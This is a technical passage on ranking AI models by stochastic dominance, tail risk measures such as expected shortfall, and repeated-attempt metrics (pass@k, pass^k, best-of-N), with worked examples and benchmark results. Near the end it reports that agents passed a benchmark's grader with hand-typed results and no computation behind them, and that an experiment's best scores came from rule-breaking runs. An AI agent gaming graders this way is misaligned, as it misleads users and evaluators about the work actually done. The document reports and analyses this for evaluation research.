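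Evaluators can choose a threshold for a single pair of models, but it is difficult to find one that gives a sensible ranking of many. Nitsure and colleagues therefore defined *relative dominance*, which has no threshold. If $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the violation ratio for the claim that model $i$ dominates model $j$, each of $k$ models gets the average

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\varepsilon_{ij},$$

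and the model with the lowest average comes first. The researchers estimated the sampling error by drawing repeated samples from the data, tested every pair with a correction for the number of tests, and combined the results by counting each model's wins.

They judged each answer by several metrics, so they also needed to combine the results into a single score. Their *metrics portfolio* converts the result on each metric to a rank, which is the share of all models' results on that metric that it beats. It then takes a weighted geometric mean of these ranks, so a very low rank on one metric pulls the whole score down.

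The main experiment covered 12 models, 5,000 instructions and 8 automatic metrics, which compared each answer with the one the user expected. As a check, the researchers used ChatGPT's pairwise judgments as a proxy for human opinion. The table shows four of their rankings. Language-model leaderboards often summarize results by mean win rate, which is in the first column.

| Model | Mean win rate, portfolio | First-order, portfolio | Second-order, portfolio | Second-order, ChatGPT scores |
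|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Koala | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Dolly v2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Moss 6B | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| MPT-7B Instruct | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Flan-T5 is sixth by mean win rate and last by second-order dominance. Nitsure and colleagues attribute the difference to its bad answers. Mean win rate measures how often a model wins but not how badly it loses. However, the same four models lead all three portfolio rankings, and a buyer who wanted only the best model would have chosen Open Assistant by any of these methods.

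Risk aversion doesn't explain much of Flan-T5's fall from sixth place, since first-order dominance already ranks it eleventh. It is also unclear what the sixth place represents, because Nitsure and colleagues define mean win rate in two ways. One is the share of other models with a lower average score, which on a single portfolio gives the same ranking as the mean. The other is the share of prompts on which a model does at least as well as every competitor. If the sixth place is based on the first definition, Flan-T5 had a middling mean and a poor lower tail. If it is based on the second, the mean may have been poor too, and a plain average would also have shown the problem.

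The portfolio's second-order ranking agreed with the ChatGPT ranking better than mean win rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers also used second-order dominance to produce the ChatGPT ranking, which gives their method an advantage.

A second experiment tested five models for toxic language: three sizes of Llama 2, MPT 30B and Falcon 40B. Each model completed about 20,000 prompts ten times, and half of the prompts were toxic. An automatic classifier scored the completions on six metrics, such as insults and threats. Across all completions, both orders ranked MPT 30B best and the largest Llama 2 worst. Among the Llama 2 models, toxicity increased with size.

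The result depended heavily on which text the classifier was given. On toxic prompts, the largest Llama 2 ranked fourth out of five when the classifier scored only the completion, and first when it scored the prompt and completion together. Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions of scores, but it can't correct for a questionable choice of what to score.

The toxicity data also showed a weakness of the common practice of subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. For one metric, this ranked the smallest Llama 2 ahead of MPT 30B, while second-order dominance put MPT 30B first. The subtraction can even lower a system's score when its results only improve. A system that scores 100 on a tenth of its tasks and 0 on the rest has mean 10 and standard deviation 30, so its adjusted score is −20, below the 0 of a system that fails every task. Subtracting only the average shortfall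 below the mean avoids this conflict with second-order dominance.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rankings are mainly useful as a demonstration of the method. Relaxed second-order dominance has since been used elsewhere, including in finance. Cerqueti, Cesarone and colleagues (2026) used a version of it in *Rank-size analysis of optimal portfolio weights with a reverse-engineering application* to choose between seven formulas for how money is divided within an investment portfolio, by comparing the distributions of the formulas' errors.

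### Where the tests are fragile

Relative dominance depends on which models are in the pool. Between J and K alone, J comes first because its ratio is lower, at 0.37 against 0.63. Suppose a third model, N, joins the pool and is no better than K at any quantile. K's average ratio falls to 0.31 because it dominates N exactly, while J's is 0.36 because N beats J in the lowest third. K now comes first, although neither J nor K has changed. A vendor could exploit this by entering a weak model that resembles its strong one. The metrics portfolio adds a further dependence on the pool because it calculates its ranks from all the models' results together.

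The theorem that justifies the second-order test assumes that scores lie between fixed limits and have a reasonably smooth density. Grades from 0 to 100 satisfy the first condition, but pass-or-fail results have no density and lognormal costs have no upper limit. Nitsure and colleagues tried their tests on simulated lognormal data, which provides useful evidence about that case but doesn't extend the theorem to it.

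The portfolio always satisfies the limits because it is built from ranks between 0 and 1, but it discards the size of a failure. If one model's worst error costs $10,000 and another's costs $10 million, each may have the lowest rank in its comparison. Converting to ranks preserves first-order dominance on a single metric, which depends only on order, but it does not preserve second-order dominance. A second-order result on ranks therefore reflects the preferences of people who are risk-averse about ranks, and people who are risk-averse about dollars may disagree with it.

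### Several metrics at once

Combining the metrics into one number can also hide how they vary together. Suppose two systems each give wrong answers to 10% of prompts and rude answers to 10%. In the first system, the wrong answers are also the rude ones, so 90% of its answers have neither fault. In the second, no answer is both wrong and rude, so only 80% have neither fault. Comparing the systems one metric at a time would show no difference between them.

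*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends first-order dominance to systems scored on several metrics. One system dominates another if their results can be paired so that the first is at least as good on every metric in every pair. With a single metric, sorting both sets of results gives the right pairing. Results on several metrics have no natural order, so the method looks for the pairing that violates the dominance condition least in total. This is an optimal transport problem, which involves matching one distribution to another while minimizing a total penalty.

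Exact dominance is even rarer here. Müller and Wiesel note that it requires two multivariate normal distributions to have the same variances and correlations. Estimation is also harder, because the error of the usual transport estimate shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ observations and $d$ metrics. With nine metrics, halving the error would take about 500 times as much data. Rioux and colleagues avoid this by adding a term that favours spread-out pairings, which makes the estimate more reliable but slightly changes the quantity being estimated. Their theorem allows unbounded scores if the tails are at least as thin as a normal distribution's, which still excludes lognormals.

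They tested the method on the same 12 models, this time with nine metrics and between 100 and 5,000 prompts. It agreed with a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgments better than two versions of the portfolio did. They suggest this is because the method captures dependence between metrics, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

Like the tests of del Barrio and colleagues, this test uses a threshold, and the resulting ranking need not be transitive. Müller and Wiesel propose a transitive alternative that needs only one transport problem per comparison. It compares the violation of dominance with the gain in a benchmark, such as the sum of the metrics' means. With that benchmark, systems with equal sums remain unranked unless they are identical. Both multivariate methods relax first-order dominance and do not account for risk aversion, and Rioux and colleagues left a risk-averse version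 to later work. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) uses expected shortfall, also called CVaR, which is the average of the worst cases.

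## Ranking by the tail: quantiles, expected shortfall and threshold probabilities

Stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of systems unranked. An evaluator who cares mainly about bad results can still rank almost any pair by comparing a single number that describes the tail. For a loss $L$ with quantile function $Q_L$, there are three common choices:

- The *quantile* $Q_L(p)$, which people in finance call value at risk. At $p = 99\%$ it is the point where the worst 1% of losses begins.
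- *Expected shortfall*, $\frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 Q_L(u)\,du$, the average loss within that worst 1%. Other names for it are CVaR and tail value at risk.
- The *exceedance probability* $P(L > t)$, which is how often the loss passes a fixed danger line $t$.

For a score, the corresponding quantities are a low quantile, the average of the lowest results, and the probability of missing a required score.

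The quantile and the exceedance probability contain the same information. A quantile gives the loss level for a chosen probability, while an exceedance probability gives the chance of losing more than a chosen amount. For example, the 99% quantile is at most $10,000 exactly when at most 1% of losses exceed $10,000. Expected shortfall also accounts for the size of the losses beyond the quantile.

Expected shortfall averages quantiles because test results often have ties. System B, which scored 100 on 70% of bug reports and 0 on the rest, has a median of 100, so averaging every result at or below the median would include all of B's results and give 70. The worst half of B's results consists of the zeros, which make up 30% of all results, and another 20% at 100, so that half averages 40. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the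 measure to cases like this, which matter in practice because many models rely on finite samples.

### Two lognormal losses

If $L$ is lognormal and $z_p$ is the standard normal quantile at $p$ (2.326 for 99%), the quantile is

$$Q_L(p) = e^{\mu + \sigma z_p}.$$

Expected shortfall needs the same step as the lognormal mean, completing the square, but with an integral that starts at $z_p$:

$$\frac{1}{1-p}\int_{z_p}^{\infty} e^{\mu+\sigma z}\varphi(z)\,dz = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}\,\frac{\Phi(\sigma - z_p)}{1-p}.$$

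The table shows the results of both formulas for the narrow system (σ = 0.5) and the wide system (σ = 1.5), each with a median cost of $1,000 per incident.

| Level | Narrow: quantile | Narrow: expected shortfall | Wide: quantile | Wide: expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,900 | $2,500 | $6,800 | $18,100 |
| 99% | $3,200 | $3,800 | $32,800 | $63,000 |
| 99.9% | $4,700 | $5,400 | $103,000 | $172,000 |

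At the 99% level, the wide system's quantile is about 10 times the narrow system's, and its expected shortfall is about 16 times as large. The narrow system's worst 1% of incidents are mostly not much worse than its 99% quantile, while the wide system's worst 1% average nearly twice its own. If the danger line is $10,000, the narrow system crosses it in about 2 incidents per million and the wide system in 62,000 per million. The wide system is worse on all three measures, but by a factor that ranges from 10 to about 30,000 depending on the measure.

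### Expected shortfall at every level

For a score $X$, the expected shortfall of the worst share $p$ is $\frac{1}{p}\int_0^p Q_X(u)\,du$. Second-order dominance, in its quantile form, compares these integrals without the factor $1/p$. One system therefore dominates another in the second order exactly when its expected shortfall is at least as good at every share up to 100%, where expected shortfall equals the mean.

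It is less obvious that this matches the other form of second-order dominance, which compares the average shortfall below each target, $\operatorname{E}(\eta - X)_+$. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, prove it with a pair of formulas from convex analysis. (They use the name "expected shortfall" for the shortfall below a target, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

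$$\int_0^p Q_X(u)\,du = \max_\eta\big[p\eta - \operatorname{E}(\eta-X)_+\big]$$

$$\operatorname{E}(\eta-X)_+ = \max_p\Big[p\eta - \int_0^p Q_X(u)\,du\Big]$$

The first formula holds because raising the target $\eta$ increases $p\eta$ at rate $p$ and the average shortfall at rate $F_X(\eta)$, so the bracket is largest at the $p$-quantile, where $F_X(\eta) = p$. If $X$ has an average shortfall no larger than $Y$'s at every target, then the bracket is at least as large for $X$ at every $\eta$, and so is its maximum. The second formula gives the converse by the same argument.

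This kind of calculation gives the quantile and the expected shortfall together. Rockafellar and Uryasev used it in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* to choose investment portfolios with a low expected shortfall.

A system with a better expected shortfall at one level can have a worse one at another. Systems E and F, neither of which dominates the other, are an example. E scores 100 on half the bug reports and 40 on the other half, and F scores 80 on seven eighths of them and 0 on the rest.

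| Share of worst results | E: expected shortfall | F: expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 0 |
| 25% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 60 | 66.7 |
| 100% (the mean) | 70 | 70 |

An evaluator who looks at the worst 10% prefers E, and one who looks at the worst half prefers F. Ranking by threshold probability is even less stable. E is more likely than F to score at least 30, less likely to score at least 60, and again more likely to score at least 90.

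When second-order dominance holds, ranking by expected shortfall never contradicts it, but ranking by a quantile can. Suppose the two lognormal systems have equal mean costs of $1,000, so that every risk-averse owner prefers the narrow one. The 80% quantile is $1,340 for the narrow system and $1,150 for the wide one, which makes the wide system look safer. Expected shortfall at that level ranks them correctly, at $1,830 for the narrow system and $3,720 for the wide one. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński point out that, in general, a quantile always respects first-order dominance but may violate second-order dominance. In practice, Nitsure and colleagues found that quantile curves gave no clear ordering of their 12 language models, while expected-shortfall curves separated the models better.

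### What a quantile leaves out

If the worst 1% of incidents for the narrow system with a median cost of $1,000 each cost $1 million, the expected shortfall would rise from $3,800 to $1 million. The 99% quantile would still be $3,200, because it only marks where the worst 1% begins, and the probability of exceeding $3,200 wouldn't change either. A developer whose contract limits only the quantile could therefore still meet it after a change that prevents many small losses but causes a few enormous ones.

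Adding the quantiles of separate risks can also understate the quantile of the combined risk. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a reasonable risk measure should have. One is that the risk of two holdings together should be no more than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose a company runs two AI systems, and each has an independent 0.9% chance per day of causing a $1 million loss and otherwise causes no loss. The 99% quantile of the daily loss is zero for each system. But the chance that at least one causes a loss is about 1.8%, so the 99% quantile for the company is $1 million. A company that checked each system separately would find no risk at this level. Expected shortfall is $900,000 for each system and about $1.01 million for both together, well below the $1.8 million sum. Expected shortfall has all four properties, as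 Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) note.

Expected shortfall is never smaller than the quantile at the same level, so an upper limit on expected shortfall also limits the quantile. If the worst 1% of incidents average $10,000, at most 1% of incidents can exceed $10,000.

Expected shortfall still isn't the best measure for every purpose. It depends on the sizes of the rarest losses, which are the hardest to estimate, and for some heavy-tailed distributions it is infinite. If a company would go bankrupt at a loss of $5 million, its creditors would care whether the loss is $6 million or $60 million, but its owners may not. In that case, the owners need the probability of losing more than $5 million.

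### Subtracting the standard deviation

Another way to penalise bad results is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. This is convenient because it needs only two numbers per system, but Ogryczak and Ruszczynski (1997) point out in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models* that such two-number methods cannot represent every risk-averse preference. Using the standard deviation makes the problem worse, because the method can then reject a system that everyone would prefer.

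In the earlier example, a system that succeeds on a tenth of its tasks ranks below one that always fails. The first system's standard deviation is three times its mean, so this happens whenever the evaluator subtracts more than a third of the standard deviation from the mean.

The same thing happens with much better systems. A system with success rate $p$ has the adjusted score $p - k\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is negative whenever

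$$p < \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}.$$

With $k = 1$, every system that succeeds less than half the time ranks below one that never succeeds. With $k = 2$, so does every system that succeeds less than 80% of the time. A smaller $k$ doesn't remove the problem, because when the success rate $p$ is near zero, the standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt{p}$, which is much larger than $p$. At a success rate of 1%, it is about 10 percentage points. The problem arises because the standard deviation counts a rare success as a deviation from the mean, just like a rare failure.

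Subtracting the variance has the same fault, and its effect also depends on the units. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system that succeeds a tenth of the time has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its adjusted score falls below zero only if more than about 1.11 times the variance is subtracted. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean is 10 and the variance is 900, so subtracting just over 0.011 times the variance is enough.

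If we instead subtract the average shortfall below the mean, which is $p(1-p)$ for this kind of system, the result is $p^2$, which is never negative. Expected shortfall is also safe, but it is less informative here because, at the worst 20%, it is zero both for the system that succeeds a tenth of the time and for the one that always fails, so it ranks them equal.

If losses are normally distributed, the mean and standard deviation are enough to calculate both the quantile and the expected shortfall. The 99% quantile is the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations, and the 99% expected shortfall is the mean plus 2.67 standard deviations. For the wide lognormal system with a median of $1,000, these formulas give results that are too low. They put the quantile at $24,000 and the expected shortfall at $27,000, while the true values are $32,800 and $63,000.

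### Tail measures on an agent benchmark

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports three tail measures for language-model agents: the worst run, the expected shortfall of the worst 20% of runs, and the share of runs that reach a threshold. The agents had to download every page of a simulated trade database, handle errors and duplicate rows, and submit a clean set of records. Eight models each did five tasks with ten seeds per task, for a total of 50 runs per model. The seed determines a task's data and is unrelated to training.

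The researchers first had to fix the benchmark. In the original version, the program around the model made all the important decisions, such as when to retry after an error, and the grading did not compare the submitted records with the correct ones. Two leading models each averaged 97.5 out of 100, a script with no language model scored 96.8, and an invented set of records scored as well as the correct set, so no tail measure could have separated the models. In the repaired version, the model makes the decisions, and the score is F1, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the model submitted.

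The table covers four of the eight models. Some of its figures are calculated from the individual run scores that Zhang and colleagues published.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.974 | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.805 |
| Worst run | 0.824 | 0 | 0.787 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 20% | 0.869 | 0.720 | 0.799 | 0.320 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 40% | 0.935 | 0.825 | 0.811 | 0.565 |
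| Runs scoring at least 0.5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Runs scoring at least 0.9 | 80% | 72% | 60% | 48% |

Fable 5 is at least as good as the other three on every row. GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 have almost the same mean, and which one ranks higher depends on the tail measure. Haiku 4.5 is ahead on the worst run, the worst 20% and the lower threshold, while GPT-5 is ahead on the worst 40% and the higher threshold.

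Haiku leads in the worst 20% only because GPT-5 scored 0 in one run, on a task that mixed several kinds of error. If that run had scored 0.81, like three of GPT-5's other runs on the task, GPT-5's expected shortfall would have been 0.801, slightly above Haiku's 0.799. Even if Haiku had the same one-in-ten chance of scoring 0 on this task, it would get through ten runs without a zero about 35% of the time, so the data are weak evidence that Haiku is the safer model. The evidence for GPT-5's lead at the 0.9 threshold is stronger. On the mixed task, GPT-5 passed 0.9 in six runs out of ten and Haiku in none, a difference that chance would produce only about 1% of the time if the models were equally good. Most of the models ran at temperature 0, but GPT-5 and Fable 5 ran at their providers' default settings, which may have added variation between runs.

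GPT-4o's poor tail is much better established. It scored 0 in six of ten runs on the task with duplicate rows, and when the researchers repeated that task 30 times, it scored 0 in 16 of them. They traced the failures to GPT-4o's first request, which always asked for page 0 of a database whose pages start at 1. In the 14 successful runs it then tried page 1, and in the 16 failures it repeated the rejected request until it gave up.

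The worst 20% of 50 runs is ten runs, the same as the number of runs per task. Haiku's ten worst runs are all ten of its runs on one task, where the contents of the pages shift between requests. Its expected shortfall is therefore its average on its hardest task and has little to do with variation between runs. This also makes the result sensitive to the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues left out a sixth task because its answer was too long for the models' output limits, and every model they tried scored close to zero on it. That was sensible, but including the task would have lowered Fable 5's mean from 0.974 to 0.82 and its expected shortfall from 0.869 to 0.17.

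### The worst of how many runs?

Zhang and colleagues describe the worst run as an estimate of the "deployment floor", the lowest performance a user should expect. But the worst run tends to get worse as the number of runs grows. If each run has a 2% chance of failing completely, the chance that the worst of $n$ runs is a complete failure is $1 - 0.98^n$. For the same system, that chance is 18% with 10 runs, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200.

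With the wide lognormal loss, the median worst incident is about $9,500 in 10 incidents, $27,000 in 50 and $121,000 in 1,000. The worst case over a few seeds therefore depends largely on how many seeds the evaluator ran, and a developer who tests more thoroughly will tend to publish a worse figure. This matters less when every system gets the same number of runs, as in this benchmark, because the comparison is then fair, though still noisy. Even then, the worst of 50 runs is not a lower bound on the performance of a system that will run a million times.

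Expected shortfall at a fixed share and the probability of passing a fixed threshold don't have this problem, since more runs bring the estimates closer to a fixed value. But both need enough data in the tail. The worst 1% of 50 runs is half a run, so the benchmark had too few runs for a useful estimate of expected shortfall at that level.

### Who chooses the level or threshold

Zhang and colleagues use the worst 20% and a threshold of 0.9 as defaults and also report a threshold of 0.5. In the comparison of GPT-5 and Haiku, the vendor of either model could find a measure in the table that puts its own model first. To prevent this, the level and threshold should be fixed before anyone sees the results, preferably by someone who isn't selling the system.

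A threshold is easier to justify when it comes from outside the evaluation, as a spending limit, an insurance deductible or a legal maximum does. A tail level such as 1% or 20% is harder to justify because it depends on how much weight the chooser gives to rare events, and people exposed to different losses can reasonably disagree about that. An insurer with large reserves might care about the worst 10% of incidents, while a small firm that one incident could ruin would consider much rarer ones.

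An evaluator can avoid choosing a single level by plotting each system's expected shortfall at every level. If one curve is never below the other, the ranking is the same at every level. If the curves cross, the plot shows where the ranking changes.

A single number can also summarize every level. One example is the average of the lower of two results drawn independently from the same system. It equals the mean minus half the average absolute difference between the two results, which is known as Gini's mean difference and is used in the study of inequality. Ranking systems by this number never contradicts second-order dominance. System E scores 55 and system F scores 61, so F ranks higher. But the number is a weighted average of the expected shortfalls, with each weight proportional to the share of results covered, so the expected shortfall for the worst 1% counts for very little. An evaluator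 worried about catastrophic failures would need different weights.

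## Repeated attempts at the same task

The tail measures above pool all of a system's results, so they don't distinguish ten runs of one task from single runs of ten tasks. The difference matters to anyone who can retry a failed task or who needs the same task to work every time.

### Variance within and between tasks

Let $p$ be a system's chance of succeeding in one attempt at a particular task. It varies from task to task, and its average $\bar p$ is the system's average success rate. As before, pass-or-fail attempts at one task have variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging this over tasks and adding the variance of $p$ between tasks gives

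$$\operatorname{E}[p(1-p)] + \operatorname{Var}(p) = \big(\bar p - \operatorname{E}[p^2]\big) + \big(\operatorname{E}[p^2] - \bar p^2\big) = \bar p(1-\bar p).$$

The terms in $\operatorname{E}[p^2]$ cancel, so the total variance depends only on the average success rate. Systems with the same average, like C and D earlier, can therefore differ only in how much of that variance is within tasks and how much is between them.

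A hypothetical "coin-flip" system succeeds half the time on every task, while a "split" system always succeeds on half of its tasks and never on the others. Both have a total variance of 0.25, which lies entirely within tasks for the coin-flip system and entirely between tasks for the split system.

Two measures separate such systems. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If attempts at the same task are independent, then

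$$\text{pass@}k = \operatorname{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \operatorname{E}\big[p^k\big].$$

| Attempts | Coin-flip: pass@k | Coin-flip: pass^k | Split: pass@k | Split: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

A programmer with a good test suite would choose the coin-flip system, which succeeds about half the time on any task, because four tries produce a working patch on nearly every task. The split system always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, so a bank that runs the same reconciliation every night would choose it and give it only the jobs it can do.

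Most real systems fall between these extremes. A mean-preserving spread of the success rates across tasks never lowers pass^k and never raises pass@k, because $p^k$ is convex in $p$ and $1-(1-p)^k$ is concave. For two attempts, pass^2 is $\bar p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p)$ and pass@2 is $2\bar p - \bar p^2 - \operatorname{Var}(p)$, so at a fixed average, an increase in variance raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount.

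With three or more attempts, one system can be ahead on both pass^k and pass@k. Suppose system R always solves a fifth of its tasks and solves each of the others 37.5% of the time, while system S never solves a fifth of its tasks and solves each of the others 62.5% of the time. Both average 50%, and their success rates have the same variance between tasks. But R has a pass^3 of 24.2% against 19.5% for S, and a pass@3 of 80.5% against 75.8%.

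Raising each task's observed success rate to the power $k$ overestimates pass^k on average. With five runs and a true success rate of one half, this estimate of pass^4 averages 14.4%, more than double the true 6.25%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) instead counts subsets of runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the estimate for a task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. This estimate is correct on average. One minus the share of sets that contain only failures gives an estimate of pass@k that is also correct on average.

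### How nearly impossible tasks limit retries

On any one task, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially with $k$. Yet in earlier experiments on mathematics problems, the average success rate over many problems improved much more slowly, with its negative logarithm falling only as a power of $k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

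One study used data from Pythia, a family of open language models, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across problems did not, because many problems had success rates close to zero. After $k$ attempts, most unsolved problems have a success rate below roughly $1/k$, so the gain from further attempts depends on how many such problems there are.

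Suppose the density of success rates near zero is $C p^{b-1}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $b$. A smaller $b$ means that more problems are nearly impossible. For large $k$, the share still unsolved is

$$1-\text{pass@}k \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,C p^{b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. (When nearly everything is solved, this share is almost equal to the negative logarithm of the success rate.) Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average improves as a power law with exponent $b$, the density near zero must have this form.

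The table compares three hypothetical systems, each with an average success rate of 10% on a single attempt. One has the same success rate on every problem. The success rates of the other two vary across problems according to beta distributions, which are commonly used for quantities between 0 and 1.

| Attempts | Unsolved: same rate on every problem | Unsolved: b = 1 | Unsolved: b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
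| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 47% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 8.3% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.9% | 6.5% |

With $b = 1$, about 0.9% of problems have a success rate below one in a thousand, and about 0.9% remain unsolved after a thousand attempts. With $b = 0.5$, the corresponding figures are 7.4% and 6.5%. Measuring only the average success rate on one attempt would not distinguish these systems.

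The problems that matter most for forecasting are the hardest to measure, since a problem that a system solves once in 100,000 attempts will probably go unsolved in 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues address this by fitting a distribution to all the single-attempt success rates and requiring it to put the right share of problems below the lowest rate the sample can detect. On simulated data with a known exponent, the relative error of this method was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success curve.

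Such a forecast cannot establish that a model will eventually solve every problem, because no finite sample can distinguish a success rate of one in a billion from zero. If some problems are impossible for the model, pass@k levels off below 100% and the power law eventually fails. A fitted density with no probability mass at zero assumes that there are no such problems.

Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ gives the matching result for pass^k. Over many runs, pass^k depends on how many tasks the system almost never fails. The calculation for pass@k also applies to an attacker who keeps sampling until a model gives a harmful answer.

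### Choosing the best of N outputs

Many outputs have a grade or a value instead of a pass or fail. A user can then generate $N$ outputs for one task and keep the best, a method called *best-of-N*. With pass-or-fail grading, the success rate of best-of-N is pass@N.

If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score of $N$ outputs is $\mu + \sigma m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. $m_N$ is 1.54 for 10 outputs, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If two systems have the same mean, the one with more spread has the higher expected best score, and enough extra spread can make up for a lower mean. For example, a system with mean 60 and standard deviation 15 has a higher expected best score than one with mean 70 and standard deviation 5 once the user generates four outputs.

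The shape of the upper tail also matters. Suppose three systems propose product designs whose values all average \$10,000 with a standard deviation of about \$5,800. The values follow a normal distribution for the first system, a lognormal distribution for the second, and a power law for the third, where the probability of exceeding $x$ is proportional to $x^{-3}$ above a minimum value. The table gives the expected value of the best design.

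| Designs generated | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$10,000 | \$10,000 | \$10,000 |
| 10 | \$19,000 | \$21,000 | \$20,000 |
| 100 | \$24,000 | \$34,000 | \$42,000 |
| 1,000 | \$29,000 | \$50,000 | \$90,000 |

The best of $N$ draws usually lies near the value that a single draw exceeds with probability $1/N$, which explains the different rates of growth. For normal scores, that value is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ when $N$ is large, so each tenfold increase in $N$ adds less than the one before. (This formula is only a guide to the growth, since at $N = 1{,}000$ it multiplies $\sigma$ by 3.72 instead of 3.24.) For lognormal values, it is roughly $e^{\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}}$, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ now on the log scale. For a power law with tail index $\alpha$, the best value grows in proportion to $N^{1/\alpha}$. Here $\alpha = 3$, so each tenfold increase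 in the number of designs multiplies the best value by about 2.15.

At ten designs the three systems are almost level, and the lognormal one is slightly ahead. A trial of that size would give little indication that one system's best design out of a thousand is worth three times another's.

The gains from best-of-N come only from spread between outputs for the same task. A system whose scores vary widely across tasks and hardly at all between runs on the same task has a large overall standard deviation but gains almost nothing from best-of-N.

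### Recognising the best output

The expected maximum is what a user gets by identifying the best output every time. If the user picks at random, the expected score is just the mean, however wide the spread. In between, suppose the user goes by a rating that equals the true score plus independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$. With normal scores and normal noise, the expected true score of the top-rated output is

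$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\, m_N, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between rating and score. If the noise is as large as the spread, the user loses about 30% of the possible gain. More spread helps twice here, because it raises the best output and also makes outputs easier to tell apart.

Errors in checking do more damage when successes are rare. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and a checker accepts all correct answers but also a share $f$ of wrong ones. A user who retries until the checker accepts something ends up with a correct answer with probability

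$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f},$$

no matter how many attempts it takes. With a 10% success rate and a checker that passes 10% of wrong answers, only 53% of accepted answers are correct. With a 1% success rate and the same checker, it is 9%. Pass@k, which ignores this problem, would approach 100% in both cases. A high pass@k is therefore a fair description of what a user gets only if checking is close to perfect, as it can be for a formal proof or an unlocked file.

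Automatic graders for agents often fall short of that. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* examined runs that Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, had graded as passes. In 1 of 22 passes for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol, it found answers that matched the reference solution without any computation behind them, such as a required result that the agent had typed in by hand. This doesn't establish that the agents intended to cheat, but a user who kept the highest-scoring run would not know whether the agent had done the work. The same problem arose in the flight-delay experiment, where the seven best scores all came from runs that broke the rules.

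### Measurements on agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks in at least one of ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10), so it solved about 42% in only some runs and never solved about 22%. The researchers also ran three models three times on each task. The last column of the table shows what pass^3 would be if a model had the same chance of success on every task.

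| Model | Average success | pass^3 | pass^3 with equal chances on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

All three models are much closer to the split system than to the coin-flip system, but each one's score drops by 9 to 15 percentage points when the model has to succeed at a task three times.

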